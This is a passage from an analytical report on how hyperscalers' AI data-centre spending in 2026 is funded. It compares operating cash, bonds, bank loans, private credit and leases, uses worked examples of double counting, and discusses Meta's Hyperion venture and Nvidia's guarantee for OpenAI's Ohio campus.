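The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and Amazon's capex from 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

The estimate also depends on whether the companies are counted separately or pooled. Counted separately, the first three fell short by about $45 billion in total, so the four companies covered roughly 78% of their capex from cash. Pooling their accounts raises the figure to about 87%, because Microsoft's surplus offsets part of the others' shortfall. Microsoft doesn't pay for Amazon's data centres, so the lower figure is the right one here. Comparing the hyperscalers' combined capex with their combined operating cash therefore makes them look less dependent on outside money than they are.

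Oracle depends most on outside financing. The data company FactSet (2026) found that Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the financial year that ended in May 2026, and planned to raise about $40 billion more the following year. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one notch above speculative grade, partly because its free cash flow was negative. Negative free cash flow also means that operating cash can't have covered all of Oracle's capital spending, whichever rule is used to estimate the share.

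FactSet calculated that the five companies' combined annual increase in debt rose from 9% of capex in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. If all of that borrowing went into capex, the cash share fell from 91% to 68%. If combined operating cash just matched capex in the later period, the cash share was 76% under the proportional rule and 100% under the capex-first rule. The claims "hyperscalers fund 70% of capex themselves" and "hyperscalers fund all of it" may therefore be based on the same accounts.

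Bahure (2026), in *Who is paying for AI?*, estimated that operating cash pays for about 60% of 2026 spending. He added $646 billion of hyperscaler capex to about $140 billion of building carried on other companies' balance sheets, for a total of $786 billion, then subtracted that $140 billion and another $175 billion of forecast bond sales. The result is another residual, and Bahure says the split is his own estimate. By his figures, operating cash covers 73% of the hyperscalers' own $646 billion. He also writes that capex will roughly equal operating cash flow, so the capex-first rule would put that share at about 100%.

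### How quickly the mix changed

A decade ago the hyperscalers' capex took up about 40% of their operating cash flow, according to Bahure. For 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh projected that capex would exceed operating cash flow. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, that the firm Arete Research expected it to fall just short.

The estimated share of capex paid from operating cash could easily depend on how capex is defined. FactSet put the five companies' cash capex at more than $690 billion for their 2026 financial years. Its figure for calendar 2026, which includes finance leases and customer prepayments, was close to $800 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total is above $800 billion.

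By the third quarter, the four largest companies were spending more on capex than they generated in operating cash, even with Oracle excluded. Their combined free cash flow was about minus $25 billion, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), with cash capex up 108% from a year earlier and operating cash up only 10.4%. S&P expects free cash flow for a group of six that also includes SpaceX to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029, 王 reports.

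Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion for the four quarters to March 2026. Six months later, the four-quarter total was minus $42.4 billion.

Alphabet had been buying back shares, but its June 2026 share sale, priced at $84.75 billion, was the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. FactSet's breakdown assigns $44.75 billion to general corporate purposes such as AI capex, including $10 billion from shares sold privately to Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion is a programme for selling shares gradually at the market price, mainly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares as pay. Alphabet would otherwise have paid that tax from its own cash, so the programme leaves more operating cash for data centres even if none of the proceeds go directly to them. Because these shares are sold gradually, a good part of the $84.75 billion may have arrived after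 the second quarter, when the Bank of England counted it.

Meta has made a smaller move in the same direction. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

PIMCO (2026) compared the boom with telecom companies' spending in the late 1990s. Relative to their assets, hyperscalers are on course to increase capex faster than the telecom companies did, but capex will take a smaller share of their operating cash. PIMCO lends to this industry and bought most of the Hyperion debt, so it has a stake in how safe the borrowers look. Still, negative free cash flow is much less dangerous for a company with Amazon's income than it was for a telecom company with few customers.

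### The average dollar and the next dollar

All the shares so far describe how the average dollar of capex is funded. They don't show where the money would come from if a company spent a little more.

Suppose the company in the earlier example, with 100 of operating cash, raises capex from 90 to 100. It still pays its shareholders 30, and it sells another 10 of bonds to cover the increase. Under the capex-first rule, operating cash still pays for 100% of capex, even though the company borrowed the extra 10.

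Amazon's accounts show something similar. Its capex rose by $94.8 billion between the two years in the table, while its operating cash rose by $37.6 billion, or 40% of the extra spending. Another $14.8 billion used up the previous year's surplus, and the remaining $42.4 billion had to come from outside money or savings. Operating cash covered 80% of total capex but only a little over half of the increase, even counting the surplus.

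The contrast was sharper at Alphabet, where capex rose by $27.4 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 while operating cash fell by $6.1 billion. Rijo calculates that the company needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. If its operations bring in $52.4 billion, as they did in the last quarter of 2025, it will be $11–21 billion short before paying any dividend.

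How a company pays for its next data centre matters most when interest rates change. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) uses a standard theory in which companies spend their own cash first because it is cheapest, then raise outside money, which costs more as they need more of it. When hyperscalers could pay for everything from cash, rising bond yields barely affected them. Once the next data centre depends on a bond, a higher yield can stop it, even if cash paid for most of the others.

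This fits Oracle and Amazon well, but not yet Microsoft, whose next dollar can still come from its own operations. In the usual version of the theory, companies sell shares only as a last resort, but Alphabet sold them when it had little debt. FactSet's explanation is that Alphabet wanted to protect its credit rating and to raise money before the expected stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI competed for investors. "The next dollar is borrowed" fairly describes most of the group in late 2026, but higher interest costs wouldn't necessarily cut construction, because companies can also spend savings or reduce what they pay shareholders.

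### What the accounts blur

Amazon's planned $220 billion of capex for 2026 includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Most of it goes to the company's cloud business, but some pays for warehouses. Suppose 25% of Amazon's $210.7 billion of capex over the latest four quarters was unrelated to AI. If Amazon would have paid for the unrelated part entirely from operating cash anyway, the whole $42.4 billion shortfall falls on AI capex, and the share of AI capex paid from cash drops from 80% to 73%. If the shortfall is spread proportionally across all capex, the share stays at 80%.

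A finance lease is close to buying on instalments, because the company uses an asset for most of the asset's life and pays over several years. Microsoft includes new finance leases in its headline capex as soon as they begin, although it has paid little cash by then. Meta instead includes the repayments in its capex as it makes them. Identical buildings could therefore appear in the two companies' capex in different years.

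Free cash flow doesn't count the full value of a new finance lease either, which flatters Microsoft because, as FactSet notes, it relies on such leases more than its rivals. The effect was smaller than usual in the latest quarter. Microsoft explained that its cash purchases had grown faster than total capex, partly because finance leases made up less of the total and partly because it pays for some equipment after delivery, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Late deliveries from outside suppliers also held its capex about $5 billion below plan. (Operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent, don't enter capex at all.)

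When a customer pays in advance for computing power, the cloud company usually counts the payment as operating cash. If the customer is a frontier developer spending money it has just raised from investors, that operating cash comes indirectly from venture equity. The cloud company's accounts record the payment but not where the customer got the money.

Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs. Chips held for sale count as inventory, so buying them reduces operating cash instead of adding to capex. Alphabet put almost $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. Its results include no explanation for the increase, but sales of TPU systems are the most likely reason. A $5.2 billion European Union fine also came out of third-quarter operating cash. Without the fine, Alphabet's cash share for the quarter would have been 92% instead of 82%,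 so a single quarter is poor evidence of a trend.

A company can cover a shortfall by spending its savings. Over one year, that money didn't come from operating cash, but over ten years it probably did, since most of the hyperscalers' savings began as profits. Savings can also come from investors. Alphabet raised about $32 billion more in the third quarter than its shortfall required, and whatever part of that it kept will look like savings when it pays for the next data centre, although the money came from new bondholders and shareholders.

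## Adding up bonds, loans, private credit and securitised debt

Bond sales are easy to track because companies announce them and commercial data firms record them. Banks report their loans to supervisors, who publish little detail. Private lenders often disclose nothing, so estimates of their lending depend on databases that cover only part of the market. Adding the published totals also counts some money twice, because borrowers frequently use money from one lender to repay another.

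### Bonds

The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts hyperscalers' bond sales at more than $100 billion in 2025. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* gives $122 billion, of which $88 billion was sold within 54 days towards the end of the year. The BIS names five hyperscalers as examples, while the OECD's list of nine also includes Apple, IBM, Alibaba and Tencent. The OECD counted only bonds that the companies sold in their own names, so its total excludes the $27.3 billion borrowed for Meta's Hyperion project, which would have raised it by 22%.

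For 2026, the choice of companies matters more than the date of the count.

| Borrowers counted | Period in 2026 | Debt sold |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies, including Nvidia | to 13 July | $244 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | to 7 August | $194 billion |
| Five cloud companies | to 8 October | $229 billion |
| All borrowers, AI-related debt | to 22 July | $489 billion |
| All borrowers, debt tied to "advanced computing" | to October | over $680 billion |

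The six-company total comes from the Chinese portal 新浪网's *AI算力烧钱不止！六大科技巨头年内发债规模已达2440亿美元* (2026), and the four-company total comes from Prior's *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (2026). The six include all of Prior's four, so Nvidia and one other company must account for at least $50 billion. The broker Tianfeng Securities counted the five cloud companies' bonds, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). Those five sold no more than $50 billion of bonds in any year from 2018 to 2024.

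Goldman Sachs produced the $489 billion estimate, which appears in 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). Goldman attributed about 40% of it, or $196 billion, to direct borrowing by hyperscalers. That amount is very close to Prior's figure from two weeks later, so the broad and narrow totals are compatible. Most of the difference between them is borrowing by other companies.

The largest total is the US Federal Reserve's $680 billion, from its November *Financial Stability Report*. This is about five times the $130 billion that borrowers raised in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026). The total covers public bond sales and Rule 144A securities, which companies can sell to large institutions without registering them with the US securities regulator. It therefore includes some debt that other analysts would call private credit.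 It excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which borrowers sell privately to a limited group of investors (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

The Fed also estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding. Fed Governor Michael Barr expected the debts of seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. Even if all $800 billion were for AI, other borrowers would owe roughly $300 billion of the $1.1 trillion, so counting only the biggest companies' bonds misses a good part of the market.

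High-yield bonds are harder to isolate. EconoTimes gives about $368 billion for investment-grade AI bonds in 2026 and $570–680 billion for broader measures that include high-yield debt. The difference, $202–312 billion, is best treated as an upper limit on high-yield debt because it includes anything else that only the broader measures count. Morgan Stanley's updated forecast had only $150 billion of high-yield debt for 2026 to 2028 combined.

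The investment-grade figure is easier to check. The Fed found that advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. If $368 billion is 31% of that borrowing, the total was about $1.2 trillion. The OECD put its $122 billion at no more than 15% of the US investment-grade market in 2025, which implies a market of at least $810 billion. A rise to $1.2 trillion is plausible, given how much more the technology companies were borrowing.

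### Bank loans and securitised debt

Banks usually finance data centre construction through syndicated loans, which a group of banks shares, and private credit funds often lend alongside them. Securitised debt or privately placed bonds often replace those loans once the building is finished. The OECD describes this sequence but gives no total for either stage.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI financing, according to the Fed, but this figure can't be used as the bank-loan line in a funding estimate. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) lists borrowers that include big technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. A loan to a utility may have paid for power lines that serve a whole city. The figure is also a stock that banks have accumulated over years,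 while a funding estimate needs the amount they supplied in a given period.

By contrast, Morgan Stanley's updated forecast includes only $50 billion of loans for 2026 to 2028. The two JPMorgan-led loans at Abilene alone came to $9.4 billion, nearly a fifth of that. The forecast probably leaves out most construction loans, perhaps on the assumption that longer-term debt will soon replace those loans. Nobody can reliably estimate bank loans' share of funding, because the available figures are $50 billion and $1 trillion and neither measures quite the right thing.

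For securitised debt, Morgan Stanley's 2025 count of about $53 billion of US data-centre bonds since 2018 is a better starting point. But issuers commonly sell these bonds under Rule 144A, so the Fed's $680 billion probably already includes those sold in 2026, and adding a separate securitisation total would count them twice.

### Private credit: 8% or 34%?

The OECD report shows that the Bank of England's figures of 9% for 2024 and 34% for 2025 are AI companies' share of the money in private credit deals, not private credit's share of AI investment. In 2025, AI companies took $59 billion of the $174 billion in those deals. If AI data centres had cost $500 billion that year, to pick a round number, $59 billion would have covered 12% of the cost.

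Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS calculated a very different share using the database PitchBook. They found that AI-related loans made up almost 8% of outstanding private loans, or over $200 billion. They counted a loan as AI-related if PitchBook filed the borrower under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". The OECD used a rival database, Preqin, and only its "Artificial Intelligence" label.

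The two percentages differ partly because the 8% is a share of all outstanding loans, while the 34% is a share of one year's deals. Aldasoro and colleagues also give figures for new lending in a footnote, which allows a fairer comparison.

| | Aldasoro and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Database | PitchBook | Preqin |
| AI lending in 2025 | over $40 billion | $59 billion |
| All private lending in 2025 | about $1 trillion (implied) | $174 billion |
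| AI share of new lending | about 4% | 34% |

The two AI totals are fairly close, but the totals for all private lending differ by a factor of nearly six, which accounts for most of the gap between 4% and 34%. Preqin's deals appear to be a much smaller sample of the market, probably one that over-represents large deals. The dollar amounts are therefore much more useful than either percentage for estimating who funds AI.

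The OECD's percentage is also volatile. It was 32% in 2016, 3% in 2019 and 29% in 2020, so the jump from 9% to 34% starts from an unusually low year. Larger deals, rather than more deals, drove the increase in 2025. A single loan the size of Hyperion's would be nearly half of the $59 billion.

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS report that AI's share of new loans had risen from almost nothing to about 4%, yet its share of outstanding loans was almost 8%. Outstanding loans are what remains of past lending, so AI's share of them shouldn't be double its share of new loans unless AI borrowers take much longer to repay or their share of new lending was higher in some earlier year. But loans to AI companies run for about as long as others, 4.7 years on average against 4.8. They don't explain the mismatch, which is a reason to be cautious about the $200 billion figure.

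Both methods classify loans by borrower rather than by what the money paid for. If a "Big Data" software company borrows to buy a competitor, the loan counts as AI lending. Loans to a property developer building a data centre for OpenAI may not count, nor may loans to a special-purpose vehicle that exists only to own one campus. The first error overstates the total and the second understates it, but nothing suggests that they cancel out. The second is probably larger, because developers and special-purpose vehicles do so much of the borrowing for buildings.

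Goldman Sachs's estimate supports that suspicion. The bank estimates, according to 中财网, that private-market data-centre deals totalled nearly $200 billion between early 2025 and July 2026, or roughly $130 billion a year. That is more than double the OECD's figure for 2025, though "private-market" deals might include equity and privately placed bonds as well as loans.

Forecasts of private lending differ just as widely. Aldasoro and other BIS economists estimated that outstanding private loans to AI companies could reach $300–600 billion by 2030, based on projected growth in AI investment of 50–300%. (Growth of 300% from $200 billion would give $800 billion, not $600 billion.) Morgan Stanley originally forecast that private lenders would supply $800 billion over the four years to the end of 2028. Most of those loans would still be outstanding then, so the bank expected more private lending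 than the BIS economists did, and two years sooner.

### From debt sold to money for AI

All the bond totals above are gross issuance, meaning everything borrowers sold. Net issuance subtracts the debt they repaid. A company that sells $30 billion of bonds and uses $12 billion to repay old ones has $18 billion of new money to spend.

Tianfeng's figures show how large the difference can become. Companies in the worldwide AI supply chain have sold $10.06 trillion of debt over the years, 金融界 reports, but only $3.21 trillion is outstanding. They have repaid about two-thirds of it. (Morgan Stanley's updated forecast of data-centre funding also happens to total $3.21 trillion, but the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

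The OECD found that hyperscalers' gross bond sales averaged 29% of their capex between 2020 and 2025, and it used that ratio as its base case for the share of future capex that bonds would fund. That gives about $1.2 trillion of bonds on its forecast of $4.1 trillion of capex for 2026 to 2030. But some of those bonds will replace old ones rather than pay for data centres. FactSet measured the net increase in debt at five of the companies and got 9% of capex for the 2024 financial year. The two figures cover different periods and companies, but a gross ratio isn't a safe measure of the share of capex that debt pays for.

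Totals can also be wrong because of what they label as AI debt. Hyperscalers often sell bonds for "general corporate purposes", which can include share buybacks, acquisitions and ordinary cloud computing. Counting all of those bonds as AI debt assumes that all the money funds AI. The broadest label, which covers companies in the AI supply chain, causes the largest distortion because those companies may have borrowed for other purposes. Tianfeng's total on that basis is $3.21 trillion, nearly three times the Fed's $1.1 trillion.

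Debt totals can also include money that nobody has borrowed yet. When a bank agrees to a construction loan, the developer normally draws the money in stages as the work proceeds. Suppose a bank commits $5 billion in 2026 and the developer draws $1 billion that year. A tally of announced deals would include the full $5 billion for 2026, but the loan would have funded only $1 billion of construction. Measures of bank exposure also often include undrawn commitments, because the bank may have to pay them out later.

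### One building, $1.45 billion of borrowing

Counting both a loan and the debt that refinances it can make borrowing look larger than the asset it paid for. Suppose a developer builds a $1 billion data centre with $300 million of its own money and a $700 million construction loan. Two years later, with a tenant in place, it sells $750 million of securitised debt and repays the loan.

| | New borrowing | Debt outstanding afterwards | Owner's money left in |
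|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $700 million | $700 million | $300 million |
| Refinancing | $750 million | $750 million | $250 million |
| Sum of deals | $1.45 billion | | |

A developer borrowed $700 million from a bank to cover 70% of the cost of a $1 billion building. It then issued $750 million of securitised debt, repaid the bank and kept the remaining $50 million (ignoring interest and fees). Adding the two deals together gives $1.45 billion of borrowing for a building that cost $1 billion. The developer might put the $50 million into its next data centre, in which case it counts as funding for that one.

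The error depends on the period the estimate covers. An estimate for the construction year alone is correct. An estimate for the refinancing year alone shows $750 million of AI borrowing, none of which funded construction unless the $50 million went into another project. An estimate for several years, such as Morgan Stanley's, can include both deals.

The bank's updated forecast includes $200 billion of securitised debt. If developers used all of it to refinance construction loans made within the forecast period, in the same proportions as in the example, about $187 billion of those loans could also be counted under private credit or bank loans. Removing the duplicates would reduce total debt from $1.75 trillion to $1.56 trillion, and debt's share of all funding from 55% to 52%. Debt would still provide more than half of the funding, although developers who refinance with other kinds of bonds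 would add to the double counting.

Comparing the debt outstanding at two dates is the best way to avoid most of this double counting. In the example, outstanding debt rises from zero to $700 million during construction and by only $50 million at the refinancing. The comparison also removes the difference between gross and net issuance, and it leaves out undrawn loans if the data include only money that borrowers have received. But it requires consistent figures for each market over time. The Fed's $1.1 trillion could be the first figure in such a series for public debt, but private loans would still be missing.

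### When banks lend to the lenders

Adding bank loans to private credit double-counts money that banks lend to credit funds, even if both totals measure outstanding debt, because the bank's loan to the fund and the fund's loan to its borrower are outstanding at once. Suppose a credit fund raises $600 million from pension funds, borrows $400 million from a bank, and lends the full $1 billion to a developer. A private credit database shows $1 billion, and the bank's accounts show $400 million of exposure to the fund. Adding the two gives $1.4 billion, but the developer received only $1 billion.

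Whether the building counts as funded by banks or by private lenders depends on the purpose of the estimate. The fund made the loan, so a table of direct lenders should put all $1 billion under private credit. A look-through table, which traces the money to whoever supplied it to the fund, should assign $400 million to the bank and $600 million to the pension funds. Either method is correct if the estimate applies it to every loan.

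If this fund had also made the $700 million construction loan in the earlier example, and had borrowed 40% of the money from the bank, the bank would have lent the fund $280 million. A careless tally would then show $1.73 billion of borrowing for the same $1 billion building.

Bank lending and private credit overlap, but the published figures don't show by how much. The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion for bank exposure includes private credit vehicles, but the Fed doesn't report them separately. Banks also provide funding lines to the special-purpose vehicles that own data centres, according to the BIS. In April 2026 the IMF called for authorities to close gaps in the data as non-bank lenders take on more debt and become more closely tied to banks. Until they do, an analyst can subtract bank loans to credit funds only by assuming what share of their money the funds borrow. At 20%, banks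 would have supplied about $12 billion of the $59 billion the OECD reports for private lending in 2025, and at 40% about $24 billion.

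## Assigning leases, project companies and guarantees

A hyperscaler can rent a new data centre instead of buying it, as Oracle does at Abilene. Its capex then excludes the building and its debt excludes the landlord's loan, even though its rent repays that loan. An analyst has to decide whose money built the data centre. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-documented case.

### How Meta got a campus without buying one

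Meta started Hyperion alone, then moved the land and unfinished construction into a joint venture in October 2025 (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture, while Meta kept 20% and agreed to manage the construction. Meta leaves the venture's assets and debts off its balance sheet because it doesn't control the decisions that most affect the venture's results, such as finding new tenants or selling the property.

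According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the venture then raised $27 billion of debt towards a total investment of about $30 billion, so debt funded 90% of the project. Meta's own leverage, measured against the book value of its equity, was 25% at the end of 2025. Lenders went beyond the usual 70–80% debt share because of two promises from Meta, and S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself.

Meta's first promise is to pay rent. It is the only tenant, under five consecutive four-year leases that run from 2029 to 2049, when the debt falls due. Meta can leave at the end of any lease.

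The second is a residual value guarantee, which protects the lenders if Meta leaves. The campus would go up for sale, and Meta would have to cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. That minimum starts at $28 billion and falls over time. If it were $24 billion when Meta left and the campus sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion. The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operation, which covers all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew.

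Rent for the first four years is $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. The debt yields 6.58%. At that rate, equal payments of about $2.5 billion a year would repay $27 billion over 20 years. If the rent doesn't change and Meta stays for all 20 years, its rent can repay the lenders in full and leave some money for the owners.

The BIS says such deals replace upfront capex with years of operating expenses, and calls them "shadow borrowing". From 2029 the rent will slightly reduce Meta's operating cash flow each year, whereas a purchase would have greatly reduced its free cash flow during construction. The deal covers only buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network connections. IT equipment for a 2-gigawatt campus would cost another $56 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, and will still count as capex if Meta buys it. So the venture keeps roughly a third of the campus's cost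 out of Meta's capex.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name for at least one percentage point less, saving over $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt. Meta says it chose this structure for speed and flexibility. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the main benefit is to Meta's share price, because investors value it like a software company and might not if it had much more in assets and debt. That is plausible, but he doesn't calculate the gain.

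The published figures don't fully agree. Meta gives $27 billion as the cost of development, while Van Nieuwerburgh gives it as the size of the debt. He says Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for its stake, but Meta reported a cash contribution of about $7 billion, some of which may be borrowed. Meta also agreed to fund 20% of development costs, or $5.4 billion. If that is in addition to the debt and Blue Owl's $2.5 billion, debt covers 77% of the total instead of 90%.

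Adding the project to Meta's capex also risks a smaller error, counting Meta's early work on the site twice. The venture paid Meta about $3 billion when it took over the site, and Meta had presumably already recorded that work as capex.

### The same $27 billion under three headings

An analyst who classifies Hyperion's funding by lender will probably count the $27 billion of debt as private credit, because Meta's adviser placed it privately with PIMCO and a few other investors. Private credit then covers 90% of the project and equity 10%. If the analyst classifies by instrument, the debt counts as a rated, investment-grade bond, so bonds cover 90% and private credit covers nothing. If the analyst classifies by who ultimately pays, the debt counts as Meta's future operating cash, so Meta covers 90% before counting its share of the equity.

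If only PIMCO's share of the debt (nearly $18 billion) counts as private credit and the rest counts as ordinary bonds, the split is 60% private credit, 30% bonds and 10% equity.

For a single campus this hardly matters, since $27 billion is under 1% of Morgan Stanley's original $2.9 trillion forecast. But many projects now use similar structures. Suppose half of the $800 billion that the bank assigned to private credit goes to project companies that issue rated bonds and repay them from a hyperscaler's rent. (The half is an assumption chosen to show the effect.)

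| Source | By lender | By instrument | By payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | 48% | 48% | 62% |
| Private credit | 28% | 14% | 14% |
| Corporate debt | 7% | 21% | 7% |
| Everything else | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Changing how the financing is assigned halves private credit's share and triples corporate debt's, even though the same companies built the same projects. A headline such as "private credit funds a quarter of the boom" therefore depends on the assignment rule as much as on any measurement.

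Classifying by lender is the best way to show who funds AI compute, because the lenders supplied the cash that paid the builders. It also shows which supervisors oversee those lenders. However, PIMCO mostly manages other people's money, so fully tracing the funds would mean identifying its clients too.

Classifying by instrument suits questions about markets, such as how much more AI debt bond investors will buy. It also helps prevent double counting, because an analyst who adds a bond total from one source to a private credit total from another needs to know which of them includes Hyperion.

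Identifying the payer matters most when estimating losses. If Meta's advertising revenue collapsed, holders of Hyperion's debt would lose money along with holders of Meta's own bonds, and a table of lenders would not show that connection. But the payer column above can't be used to estimate funding for 2025–28, because it counts construction as paid for with money that Meta won't earn until 2029 at the earliest.

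### Leases that haven't started

Most future rent does not appear on balance sheets, because American companies generally record a lease as a liability only when the building is ready for use. Before that, they disclose the payments in a note to the accounts.

Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) explains two further rules that can keep part of the obligation off the balance sheet once a lease starts. A company includes a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew (a likelihood above 70%), and it records an expected payment under a residual value guarantee only if that payment is "probable". Suppose Meta thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing its first Hyperion lease. Renewal isn't reasonably certain, and the 40% chance of leaving doesn't make a guarantee payment probable, so Meta would record neither the later rent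 nor the guarantee payment.

Van Nieuwerburgh slightly overstates the case in arguing that one of the two liabilities is certain to come due, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. Still, a company that plans to stay for 20 years can report only four years of rent. At the initial rate, Meta's rent for the full 20 years would be about $62 billion, five times the lease commitment it discloses.

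Moody's has good reason to think the uncertainty is real, because a tenant that renews its lease will usually also have to replace its short-lived chips, which is a much larger decision than whether to keep the building.

The five hyperscalers had $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, according to Moody's. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that hadn't started, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Their commitments for leases that hadn't started had reached $1.09 trillion by early August 2026, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

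| Company | Leases not yet started |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329 billion |
| Meta | $279 billion |
| Oracle | $260 billion |
| Amazon | $137 billion |
| Alphabet | $85 billion |
| Total | $1,090 billion |

Amazon's figure is harder to compare with the others because the company also leases warehouses, offices and aircraft. Microsoft's figure was $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to 9fin, a credit-market news service. Meta signed another $68 billion of leases in July, after the date of its figure in the table. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) reported that the five companies' total was about $1.3 trillion by November.

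Credit analysts have disagreed about how to treat these deals. IFR (2026), a capital-markets magazine, reported that Moody's criticism in February put it at odds with S&P. But S&P has since included Oracle's $260 billion in its forecast of the company's adjusted debt, according to Reuters. Oracle is the most exposed. Its unstarted leases are nearly seven times the lease liabilities on its balance sheet, and it has warned that its customers' contracts may end before its own leases do.

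Hyperscalers and chip makers have also promised to buy equipment that their suppliers haven't delivered. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of leases not yet started at the five hyperscalers, and another $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five plus Nvidia and Broadcom (Axios, *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*). Google's commitments alone had risen to $707 billion, from $72.5 billion in 2025. The purchase total is rougher than the lease total because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count these commitments differently (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*).

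### Why a commitment can't be added to spending

Adding Morgan Stanley's $2.8 trillion of commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would not give the true cost of AI, because rent and construction spending can cover the same buildings. At Hyperion, for example, the venture spends $27 billion on construction, and Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent. Adding the two gives $39 billion for buildings and infrastructure that cost $27 billion. The rent repays the venture's owners and lenders, so it doesn't pay for any additional data centre.

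Lease payments are also spread over many years, mostly 15 to 19 in Oracle's case. Spread evenly over 17 years, Oracle's $260 billion comes to about $15 billion a year. A payment due in 2040 is worth less than one due today, so at an interest rate of 6%, the whole stream would be worth roughly $160 billion when the leases began. That is closer to the liability Oracle will eventually record, and it explains why Reuters warns against adding the $1.09 trillion to the companies' debt.

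Purchase commitments fall due much sooner. In July, Nvidia (2026) expected to pay $267 billion of its $279 billion in supplier commitments by the end of its 2029 financial year. Meta's commitments fall due more slowly. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $238 billion outside its leases in March, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers and data centres, with only $90 billion due by the end of 2027. When Meta takes delivery of a server it ordered, the purchase moves from commitments to capex. If a server ordered this year arrives next year, adding this year's commitments to next year's capex counts it twice.

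Adding up commitments across companies can also count the same hardware twice. Nvidia has promised to buy memory from its suppliers, and hyperscalers have promised to buy systems that contain that memory. Morgan Stanley's $1.7 trillion figure covers both kinds of company, so it can include the same memory chip once at the supplier's price and again in the price of a finished system.

Some of the money may never be spent. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some supply agreements before it places firm orders. Meta has a further obligation to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity, but that obligation shrinks if the provider finds other customers.

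Commitments are still useful in a funding estimate because they help explain who was willing to lend. Morgan Stanley notes that developers and suppliers can borrow against a hyperscaler's promise long before the hyperscaler pays anything. The estimate should count that borrowing under the type of lender that provided it and list the promise separately, ideally with the year each payment is due, to help forecast future capex.

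### Guarantees for other companies' rent

Frontier developers can't reproduce Hyperion's financing by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, Van Nieuwerburgh writes, so a lender has little reason to finance a 20-year building backed only by their rent. They can rent from a hyperscaler, as OpenAI does at Abilene, or get a company with stronger credit to promise to pay if they don't.

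Nvidia has made such a promise for OpenAI's campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy will build and own. The amount fell from the $250 billion mentioned in press reports in July to less than $120 billion in mid-August, and the companies settled on $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The terms are in Nvidia's accounts. If OpenAI defaults, the guarantee covers defined parts of its rent and power payments for 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The guarantee grows as each of nine phases of construction finishes, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and then shrinks over each 20-year lease. It ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

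In return, the site will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can also choose to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. Nvidia (2026) announced at the signing that it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which counts as funding, unlike the guarantee.

None of the $105 billion guarantee pays for construction. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power connections for 4.25 gigawatts of equipment would cost about $66 billion, after allowing for cooling and other overheads. Counting the guarantee as funding would give the site more money than the buildings and connections cost, even before any actual loans were included. The guarantee is larger because it covers up to 20 years of payments.

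The guarantee also gives construction lenders little protection at first, since each part generally takes effect only when the relevant lease begins. Cleary Gottlieb warns that if a developer doesn't finish a building on time and on budget, the lease and any guarantee attached to it may never take effect.

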